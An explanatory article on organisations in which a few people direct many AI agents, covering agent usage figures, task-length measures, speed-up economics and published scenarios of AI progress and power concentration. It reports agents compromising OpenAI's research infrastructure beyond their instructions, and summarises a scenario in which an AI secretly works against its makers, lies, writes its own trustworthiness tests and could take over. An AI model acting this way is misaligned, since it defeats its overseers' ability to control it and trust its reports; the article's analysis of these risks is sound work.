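# AI-accelerated organisations under human control: small teams, large-scale work and the risks that follow

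## What is an AI-accelerated organisation in which humans keep control?

An AI-accelerated organisation is a company, public agency or looser group that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to multiply its output while people keep the right to decide what it does. It can be as small as a three-person start-up or as large as a ministry. The worry about such organisations is what a few people could do with so much additional labour, whereas much of the public argument about advanced AI concerns machines that replace people or escape their control.

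Suppose an insurer wants to replace its claims software. Some years ago it would have set up a department of analysts, programmers, testers and manual writers. Now it gives the job to a team of ten, who divide it into several hundred pieces and assign each piece to an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a code editor or a database, to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each step. One agent lists the rules contained in the old code. Another rewrites the module for car claims, runs the tests and tries again when two fail. The ten people decide what the new software should do, review the agents' work, send much of it back, approve the computing bill and can stop one agent or all of them. Their authority to set goals, approve actions, spend money and stop the work makes up their decision rights.

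The insurer is imaginary, but OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, works this way on a smaller scale. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of its researchers ran at least four agents at the same time and over a tenth ran at least sixteen, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Three hundred agents among ten people would mean thirty each, nearly double sixteen. Such counts also overstate how much each person directs. OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), included agents that other agents had started, so a researcher with sixteen may have given only a handful of orders. Fortune (2026) also reported in September that a few users seemed comfortable with many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which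 results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### How large a task, and how much faster

The size of the tasks that agents can complete matters as much as the number of agents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this size with the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR staff proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is calculated. To estimate the human time, METR mostly pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human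 time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. At the horizon length it succeeds half the time on average, but its chances vary widely between tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on skilled newcomers, such as a freelancer in the first week, and a colleague who knows the code would often need much less time.

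METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them up. In a truly long task, each repair uncovers a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. So adding agents lets the insurer's ten people cover more work at once, but it doesn't lengthen the horizon. Somebody still has to divide the work into pieces that fit the horizon and combine the results.

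Speed-up is how many times faster a person or team finishes the same work with AI than without it, or than with an earlier AI. If the ten would need five years by hand but six months with agents, their speed-up is ten. An individual's speed-up can differ greatly from a company's. In informal polls in October 2026, staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR researchers who examined the company from August to October put its pace of improvement at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR gave the polls very little weight. The answers were quick guesses, and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally.

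The factor of two describes how quickly Anthropic's models improve on well-defined tests, which is related to speed-up but not the same. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and was sure that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, since Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

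### Where the scenario begins and ends

An organisation becomes AI-accelerated when its people hand over whole tasks to AI and spend their days choosing, checking and correcting. A law firm doesn't qualify just because a lawyer asks a chatbot to tidy a letter, since she still does the work herself and the firm needs about as many lawyers as before.

In the most extreme case, AI runs the firm and no person sets its goals or could halt its work, though the firm may still have shareholders and a registered address. People might bring this about on purpose. *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter by the commentator Zvi, describes a debate about handing the future over to AI. Zvi opposes a handover, but he expects very strong forces to push towards one once somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

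AI could also take control against its owners' will. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in Mother Jones, expects that a feedback loop of AI improving AI would produce systems able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Many of the premises behind such warnings are disputed. In a takeover, the owners' intentions would soon stop mattering, whereas nearly everything in an AI-accelerated organisation depends on them.

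There is no sharp line between these cases, because a company can loosen its supervision a little every month. A workable test is to ask who could order the work to stop today, and whether it would actually stop.

The scenario therefore assumes that the AI does broadly what people ask of it, and that named people can direct the work and stop it. The AI may still make mistakes or misunderstand requests, but it does not pursue aims of its own against its owners.

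Events in 2026 put some strain on both. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's view, though he reports that most feedback on the model was negative. A more serious case came on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. People could still stop the work after agents had gone well outside their instructions.

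An organisation can restrict work on one model without much reducing the total computing power it uses. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power for that class of model fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models made up about 85% of the drop, and the total in the workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

### What a scenario analysis can and cannot do

A scenario analysis works out what would follow if certain conditions held. A forecast attaches a probability, and usually a date, to an event. "If ten people can direct three hundred agents, an insurer can do without a software department" belongs to a scenario. "By the end of 2028 one insurer in five will have closed its software department" is a forecast, which anyone can check in 2029. The scenario can be sound even if no insurer ever closes its software department, as long as the conclusion follows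 from the conditions. Some published scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, mix the two, and readers easily mistake a vivid story for a probable one, even though each detail that makes the story more vivid also makes it less likely to come true as a whole.

Readers of a scenario can start with its assumptions, which should be stated openly so that others can reject them. They can then check its internal consistency, often with simple arithmetic. If three hundred agents each finish one piece of work an hour and ten people share the job of checking every piece, each person has thirty results an hour to examine, or two minutes for each. An author who promises both full output and careful checking has to explain how both are possible.

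A useful scenario also includes signs that would show whether the world is moving towards it. One is the number of agents per person. Another is how often people must intervene. Over the six months before its September post, OpenAI found at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If that share stayed the same for years, a team of ten with several hundred agents would have little time for anything except intervening. If it fell to almost zero while companies lost track of who could halt their agents, the scenario to worry about would be the firm with nobody in charge.

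### Why obedient AI can still be dangerous

An AI that does just what its owners ask can be dangerous because replacing people weakens a check on those owners. Large projects, such as building a railway or surveilling a population, used to need many people, who could refuse an order, leak it to a newspaper or quit. If AI agents do the work, whoever gives the orders depends on far fewer people who might object.

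### The position at the end of 2026

The horizon has lengthened quickly on METR's tests. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded values of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last value is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks.

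METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main result from The Information, a technology news outlet: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the newer rate held for a year, the length would grow tenfold, to about ten working weeks.

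That week refers mainly to work whose success a program can check. METR also had models design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work and none met its standard for employees.

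The numbers are also lower inside the AI companies. OpenAI's second post titled *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, its estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, whereas METR's tests suggest a week. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

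Naam sets a stricter standard, success four times in five. After an adjustment in the AI's favour, he finds that AI meets it on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. He estimates that extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from how human working time is measured, since an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers. Even a tenfold difference would leave the extrapolated estimates three to four times too long, and the Google and OpenAI figures look like the better guide for planning the insurer's project.

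Use of AI agents has grown faster than their success. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents together worked fewer hours than its research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human one, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives a figure of 5.7 per researcher, taken from the November post. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly objects that 3.1 times the running time need not mean 3.1 times the science. At list prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 each, so a team of ten at that upper rate would spend $230,000 a day. OpenAI makes these tools, and its researchers are probably among their keenest users, so an ordinary insurer would use them less.

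The company also asked research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount, which, taken literally, means six people with agents were worth ten without them.

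## What scenarios have been written, and where do they differ?

The insurer with its ten people and three hundred agents is one scenario for how people might keep control of AI. Since early 2025, researchers, think tanks and the head of an AI company have published much longer ones. They differ in how powerful AI is, from better office software to a system that could bring down a government if the committee controlling it gave the order.

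### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect the slowest change. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. A laboratory can train a better model in months, but a hospital needs a usable product, and then has to test it, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator. Where mistakes could do serious harm, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do. They also distrust benchmarks, because passing a law exam is evidence that AI methods have improved, but not that a law firm can use the model.

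Radiology fits their picture. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

*AI as Normal Technology* describes a scenario in which people and organisations hold most of the control, and predicts that controlling AI will take up a growing share of people's work. The insurer's claims handlers, for instance, would stop handling claims and start setting limits for the agents that do. Most firms would become AI-accelerated to some degree, so no single firm would gain much advantage over the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor consider accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). They want governments to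 improve resilience (society's ability to absorb harm and recover) and to help AI spread. A reviewer in the law journal Jotwell interprets them as saying that ordinary law and institutions can control AI.

Some critics accept that AI's effects may start slowly but reject the conclusion that it is a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that effects can arrive gradually at first and still end up unlike those of any earlier technology. She also thinks that controlling AI will require technical breakthroughs. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions made by a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. People moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle, but the post's writer cannot see what work they would move to next.

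Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never used "normal" to mean "small", since they count electricity as normal too. They offer their scenario as the median outcome and include predictions that could prove it wrong. They have said less about who makes the decisions in a firm with an automated executive. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* contain only one line on the role of labour, which is that everything will change "yet mostly stay the same".

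The argument that adoption will be slow is much stronger for hospitals than for small software teams. Within one summer, OpenAI's agents overtook its research staff in hours worked, and a start-up with no regulator and no old systems could change just as quickly.

### Keeping AI a tool

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, expects far more capable AI within years unless governments prevent it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would let companies build systems strong in one or two of these, but not systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans. He calls the permitted systems Tool AI.

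Under Aguirre's plan, governments would measure and cap the computing power developers use to train and run AI, partly through features built into the chips. Anyone who built a system combining the three properties would be liable for all resulting harm, even without negligence, while makers of more limited systems would have legal protection. He thinks the plan is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He lists concentrated power first among the dangers, though his deepest worry is that nobody could control superhuman AI at all. He adds that many of the dangers would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted.

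*AI Pathways* (2025), written by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, turns the idea into a scenario that runs to 2035. Petrini and Erkers consulted Aguirre and 25 others. In their Tool AI pathway, controllable and often narrow systems speed up research without replacing human judgement. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets, and pay citizens a dividend.

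Their other pathway, d/acc, stands for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was among the contributors. This pathway is less about how autonomous the AI is than about who owns the systems people depend on. Communities run solar panels and batteries that earn money from the electricity grid and supply power when it fails. Seed co-operatives supplement large farms. Petrini and Erkers warn of a divide between richer communities that could afford several days of backup power and poorer ones that could not.

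Both pathways drew objections in the comments on the Foresight Institute's launch post. One commenter pointed out that batteries that can cover several days are still prohibitively expensive. They were also surprised that nearly every expert interviewed preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term, because only one of 39 respondents to their own survey had voted to ban AI agents. A member of the project replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim stage, after which a better-prepared society could still build AGI. The commenter's survey was small and implied a permanent ban, so its result hardly conflicts with the experts' preference.

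A harder problem is that companies already depend on agents. A government that wanted Tool AI now would have to take agents away from users such as OpenAI's researchers, who would sooner lose much of their team than their agents. Foresight Institute presents both pathways as starting points for critique, not as predictions or endorsements.

### Capable agents owned by five companies

*The future of AI* (2025), by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast, because AI automates AI research, or levels off, and in whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

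"Big AI" is the scenario closest to the insurer. Agents carry out long workflows to meet goals people set, but they make too many mistakes to work unsupervised. Five American companies lead. Training the best models costs billions, and these companies also control the chips, cloud services and routes to customers. After a wave of deepfakes of the President and key allies, the US government restricts large open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone with the hardware can run. The leading American developer of such models has already started keeping its best ones closed under pressure from investors.

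The story then splits in 2027. In the ending "The agent economy", the European Union requires publicly funded models to be open, and a European company builds a competitive one. By the end of the year, agents resemble interns who can manage projects of several hours but need frequent guidance. Freelancers and small firms that use them well flourish, and customers who dislike the American platforms can often switch to slightly weaker open agents.

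In "Silicon blackmail" the American restrictions reach cloud providers abroad, and Europe never gets its alternative. Rumours spread that the five companies have agreed not to compete. AI manages their legal reviews, personnel and product strategy, and they use the time saved to start new businesses in law and recruitment. When Brussels enforces its rules, the companies hint at leaving, and within weeks begin to pause their services across the EU. The agents are about as capable as in the happier ending, but here European customers have no other provider to switch to.

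This scenario depends on Chinese companies staying more than a year behind and on the restrictions on open models working. If either assumption failed, the five would have much less leverage. The Centre for Future Generations uses its scenarios to show how assumptions about progress and concentrated power create different problems for governments, and does not offer this one as a prediction. The scenario's assumption about capability now looks modest, since OpenAI's agents already complete many several-hour research tasks on their own.

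Barichella's (2026) study for the Jacques Delors Institute, which looks ahead to 2035, starts from similar agents that perform whole streams of work. Barichella worries that the industry has put ease of use ahead of human control, and calls for kill switches that could deactivate an agent immediately. A kill switch would help against a disobedient agent, but it would not help the European customers in "Silicon blackmail", because the people who control the switch are making the threat.

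### Superhuman AI that obeys

In the slowdown ending of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), ten to twenty people command superhuman AI. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has built Agent-4, an AI that speeds up AI research seventyfold and secretly works against its makers. The company's Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and train Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning they can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only twentyfold, but its successors become both obedient and superhuman. By April 2028, almost a million copies of Safer-4 work on AI research at forty times human speed. Their number and speed alone make them equivalent to nearly forty million researchers, and each copy is also much smarter than any person.

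Meanwhile the President has merged the rival American companies into OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The committee, which now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, holds the decision rights. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave, and its formal orders outrank those of individual leaders. Every member can also read the logs of the others' conversations with the models, so that nobody can use superhuman AI to plot against a colleague.

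Some committee members still fantasise about taking over the world. They could give the AI a secret loyalty to a particular person or group, but this would be hard to hide from engineers who can read the model's reasoning. Some of these members also have scruples, while others fear that their accomplices or the AI would betray them. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both main parties equal access to AI advice, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise talk to the press.

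People outside the committee have very little say. The public receives a smaller version of the AI and does not know that this version has instructions to improve the public's view of AI. Around 2030, AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls. This is the better of the two endings of *AI 2027*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

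Even the committee's control is doubtful. By the spring of 2028 its human researchers cannot keep up, and AI systems have written most of the tests meant to prove them trustworthy. The committee can give any order, but it has no independent way to know whether the AI is obeying.

Much of the criticism concerns the dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes an expert who argued that AI would need many more practical skills, and that the inertia of the real world would delay complete change. In a note added in November 2025, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been its most likely single year for AGI and that its median estimates were later. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that the group then pushed back its date for fully autonomous coding. The group also stresses that it was trying to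 predict accurately and does not recommend either ending.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, imagines AI on a similar scale. He supposes that around 2027 a country of 50 million people appears, all of them more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to think ten times as fast as we do. These people represent copies of an AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

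Amodei's first concern is that the country might have aims of its own. If it simply follows orders, as mercenaries do, terrorists might use some of its people to cause destruction, or the dictator or company that built it might use all of them to dominate the world. Even a peaceful country could put huge numbers of people out of work, and rapid change could cause unforeseen harm.

The mercenaries are the closest match to an AI-accelerated organisation, because what they do depends on who employs them. Amodei's remedies include export controls on chips and legal limits on surveillance with AI. He wrote in January that such AI might be only a year or two away, though Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his caveat that continued exponential progress "is not certain".

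Amodei's critics mostly object to how he presents his own role. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* complains that he treats the commercial race as inevitable, when leaders like him choose to run it. Quartz reads the essay partly as an advertisement for Anthropic as the company that worries about AI's risks. The nearest thing to a reply came in February, when Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was gathering in a few companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident". Describing this as almost accidental lends some support to the UIC complaint that he plays down the choices leaders make.

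### Why the authors disagree

| Scenario | How capable is the AI? | Who holds the decision rights? | How many organisations have it? | What keeps people in charge? | Which danger comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor | Powerful, but adopted over decades | People and organisations across the economy | Very many | Ordinary institutions, and jobs that consist of controlling AI | No single one: accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment |
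| Tool AI, Foresight Institute | Advanced, often narrow, with limited autonomy | The people who use the tools | Many | Limits on autonomy and generality | The risks of building AGI |
| d/acc, Foresight Institute | No fixed level | Communities and networks | Very many | Dispersed ownership and strong defences | Fragile, centralised systems |
| Big AI, Centre for Future Generations | Projects of several hours, with guidance | Company executives | Five leaders, plus open rivals in one ending | The AI's unreliability, which makes supervision necessary | Corporate power |
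| Slowdown ending, AI Futures Project | Far beyond any human | A committee of ten to twenty | One in America and a weaker one in China | Obedient AI, readable reasoning at first, and shared logs | AI with aims of its own, then a seizure of power |
| Country of geniuses, Amodei | Beyond Nobel laureates in most fields | Whoever controls the data centre | One in the thought experiment | Careful training, export controls and legal limits | AI with aims of its own, then misuse |

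The scenarios differ mainly in how capable the AI becomes and how widely it spreads. "Big AI" and the slowdown ending both put the best AI in very few hands, so they differ mostly in capability. In "Big AI", five companies whose agents need supervision can cripple Europe's digital services, but the European Commission can refuse to give in and accept the damage. In the slowdown ending, no government outside the committee's circle has that choice once the AI is superhuman.

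The two endings of "Big AI" show the effect of how widely AI is available, because the agents are similar in both and only the alternatives differ. Wide access also has dangers. In one ending of the Centre's "Plateau" scenario, a research group breaks the safeguards on a powerful open-weight model, and criminals use the altered versions for ransomware attacks on shops, logistics firms and town governments.

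These assumptions also explain the authors' policies. Narayanan and Kapoor can recommend spreading AI because they expect society to have decades to adapt. Amodei fears both terrorists and dictators, so neither wide access nor tight control reassures him. Whether the AI obeys is a separate question, and it determines which ending of *AI 2027* occurs. In the other ending, a small group again holds superhuman AI, but the AI has its own aims and kills almost everyone.

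The AI Futures Project has since tried to change both variables at once in *AI 2040* (July 2026), a recommendation written as a story. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes several companies in several countries advancing slowly, with everything open to outside inspection except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had earlier told the interviewer Rodriguez that concentration troubled him because, if one to five companies each ran millions of copies of a few top models, about ten "minds" would decide almost everything.

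Supporters of faster development dismiss the fear behind the plan. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group is not against growth, but that people must avoid the dangers to enjoy the benefits. A more practical difficulty is that two rival governments would have to verify each other's restraint for a decade. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls the plan a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and the group's own subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of".

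## Why would AI let a small team do the work of a large one?

Most of these scenarios assume that a few people with AI can do the work of many. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that even if AI stopped improving, a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee would direct a pyramid of agents. They add that if AI kept improving while people still set the research directions and judged the results, 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

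### Labour that can be copied

To hire thirty more programmers, the insurer would have to advertise, interview and negotiate, then wait while they learned the old code. It can start thirty more agents in minutes and stop them the same evening. Agents can work through the night, though the insurer has to pay for their computing power. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked a total of 800 hours on an AI safety problem and used roughly $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 an hour.

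Copying matters because much expertise is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and cannot write it down as rules. A claims expert with twenty years' experience can apply hers only during her own working hours. Once an AI has learned similar expertise, firms can run as many copies of it as their computing power allows, as *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) points out. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay about the companies that build AI, predicts that their effective workforces will soon grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, mostly made up of AIs that can work around the clock.

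Thirty copies of one model know the same things and are likely to miss the same faults, so counting them as thirty new programmers leaves out the different experience that thirty people would bring.

### Fewer people to keep informed

A small team also spends less time keeping its members informed. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten people have 45 pairs and a hundred have 4,950. If every pair needed ten minutes a week to update each other, each person would spend an hour and a half on it in the team of ten and sixteen and a half hours in the team of a hundred.

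A sensible company of a hundred people sets up departments and managers instead of having everyone coordinate with everyone else. If each person except the head reports to one manager, 99 links are enough. But messages then take longer to arrive and lose detail, so size still makes coordination harder. AI agents have to be consistent with each other too, and three hundred of them form 44,850 possible pairs. Their messages use computing power, which costs less than meetings, but somebody still has to notice when two agents have interpreted the same rule differently.

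Handing work from one person to another is also expensive. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes production as a sequence of steps that firms bundle into jobs, weighing the benefits of specialisation against the costs of coordination. AI can take over several neighbouring steps as a "chain". Suppose replacing one module of the insurer's software means reading the old rules, writing new code, testing it and updating the manual. If AI can only write the code, a person has to prepare its instructions and pass on the result, but if it can do all four steps in a row, a person deals only with the finished module.

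The gains can therefore come in jumps. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, an improvement at one step brings gains only once AI is good enough to make longer chains of steps worthwhile. Giving AI a step that a person would do better can even make sense if it keeps the chain unbroken.

AI can also remove some hand-offs by helping people work outside their own field. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that security staff used Claude to analyse unfamiliar code and safety researchers used it to visualise their data. Without Claude, they might have had to wait for another team's help.

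### How many agents one expert can support

An economic theory of how many workers one expert can support predates AI agents by two decades. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) argues that when matching problems with people who can solve them is hard, it makes sense for production workers to learn the common problems and pass the exceptional ones to specialists. At the insurer, a clerk would settle a claim for a cracked windscreen but ask a senior colleague about a car that caught fire on a ferry.

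Ide and Talamàs add AI to a version of this theory. Let z be the share of problems that a worker can solve alone, and let h be the time an expert spends on one request for help, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one task. A team of n workers takes up a fraction h × n × (1 − z) of the expert's time, so she can support n = 1/(h(1 − z)) workers before her time runs out. If workers solve 80% of their problems and each request takes a tenth as long as a task, she can support 50 workers. At 90% she can support 100, and at 98%, 500.

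The insurer's ratio of thirty agents per person looks modest by comparison. If answering a request takes a tenth as long as a task, the agents need to solve only two thirds of their problems without help.

But agents work faster than people, so they also ask questions sooner. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, one task in five needs an expert's help, and each request takes the expert six minutes. She can answer ten requests an hour, enough for 50 tasks. Fifty agents working at human speed would take up all her time, and so would ten agents working five times as fast. The number of tasks finished per hour of expert time is therefore a better guide to what a team produces than the number of agents.

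The formula also assumes that workers recognise when they need help, but an agent can submit a wrong answer without flagging a problem. If the expert therefore has to spend six minutes on every task, rather than on one in five, she gets through ten tasks an hour instead of 50.

Ide and Talamàs compare AI that carries out tasks itself with AI that only gives advice. AI that only gives advice mostly benefits the least knowledgeable people, who get help with hard problems and face no new competition for routine work. AI that carries out tasks itself mostly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can use cheap labour to apply their expertise more widely, and it leads to higher total output. If this AI knows as much as the people who were specialists before it arrived, it also answers questions, and some of those specialists go back to routine work.

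In their main analysis, Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. The figure of $23,000 a day for each of OpenAI's heaviest users suggests that few insurers could yet assume the same. *The Turing Valley* (2024) keeps the assumption but lets people and AI know different things, rather than more or less of the same thing. Together they can solve problems that neither could alone, so a team has a reason to keep its experts even where AI knows far more about some parts of the work.

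A firm that could do its old work with fewer people might also decide to do more work. Fourie's 2026 working paper, *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory in which one leader supplies judgement and the other members carry out the work. When AI makes that work cheaper, the laboratory takes on more of it and still needs people for the tasks AI cannot do. At Fourie's benchmark values, AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. His formulas then imply that a laboratory with half its tasks automated would do about 4.5 times as much work and employ 2.2 times as many people.

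Fourie's median estimate is that employment begins to fall only when AI covers about 91% of the tasks, with a range from 75% to 97%. If no task needed a person, the team would eventually shrink to its leader. Data on team sizes up to 2025 show no detectable effect in either direction, which Fourie attributes to how few researchers were using agents by then.

### The work that stays slow

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 90 of them a hundred times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, but the other ten remain, so the project takes 10.9 hours and is about 9.2 times faster overall. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole speeds up by 1/((1 − p) + p/s). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the other ten hours, so this project can't become more than ten times faster.

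| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | That share runs 100 times faster | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Anthropic's larger figures require AI to take over almost all of the work. A hundredfold gain requires at least 99%, and a thousandfold gain at least 99.9%. Yet Favaro and Clark describe setting the direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. If people kept 5%, the gain could not exceed twentyfold. Favaro and Clark acknowledge this limit and cite Amdahl's law. Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and employees come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

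Human work may not become a smaller share of a project as the project grows. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides a task into small decisions, some of which are new to the AI and need human judgement. In this deliberately simple model, human effort either grows in proportion to the size of the task or stays constant, with nothing in between. If a fixed share of the insurer's project always raised new questions, doubling the project would double the number of decisions its ten people had to make.

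Economists use the idea of weak links to make a similar argument about whole economies. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models every task as essential, so total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task, even with an infinite supply of all the others. Total output is Y = (ΣYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), where Yᵢ is the output of task i and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes substitution hard. If σ is one half and each task is weighted by its share of the work, this becomes the speed-up formula.

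Jones and Tonetti also apply the idea to American business since 1950. They estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after that year, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. By this estimate, most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks. The figure is preliminary, and they identified which tasks firms had automated, and when, by asking ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic". If new tasks matter as much for a small team, it would gain more from an agent that can take on extra work, such as dealing with the regulator, than from one that writes code twice as fast.

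So the limit rises as AI learns new kinds of work. When p rises from 90% to 99%, the highest possible speed-up goes from 10 times to 100 times. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors is enough to make growth explode within six years. Jones and Tonetti find a much slower acceleration. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Even if the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes only around 2060.

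People can also use the time they save to do the remaining work better. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that the average share of tasks AI can do is a misleading measure, because the bottlenecks matter more. In their model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one bad step spoils the product, just as the failure of a rubber O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model also assumes that when machines take over some tasks, workers spread their time over the rest. For example, an underwriter who no longer types up policies can spend the whole day on difficult risks. The speed-up formula leaves out this gain in quality because it measures only time.

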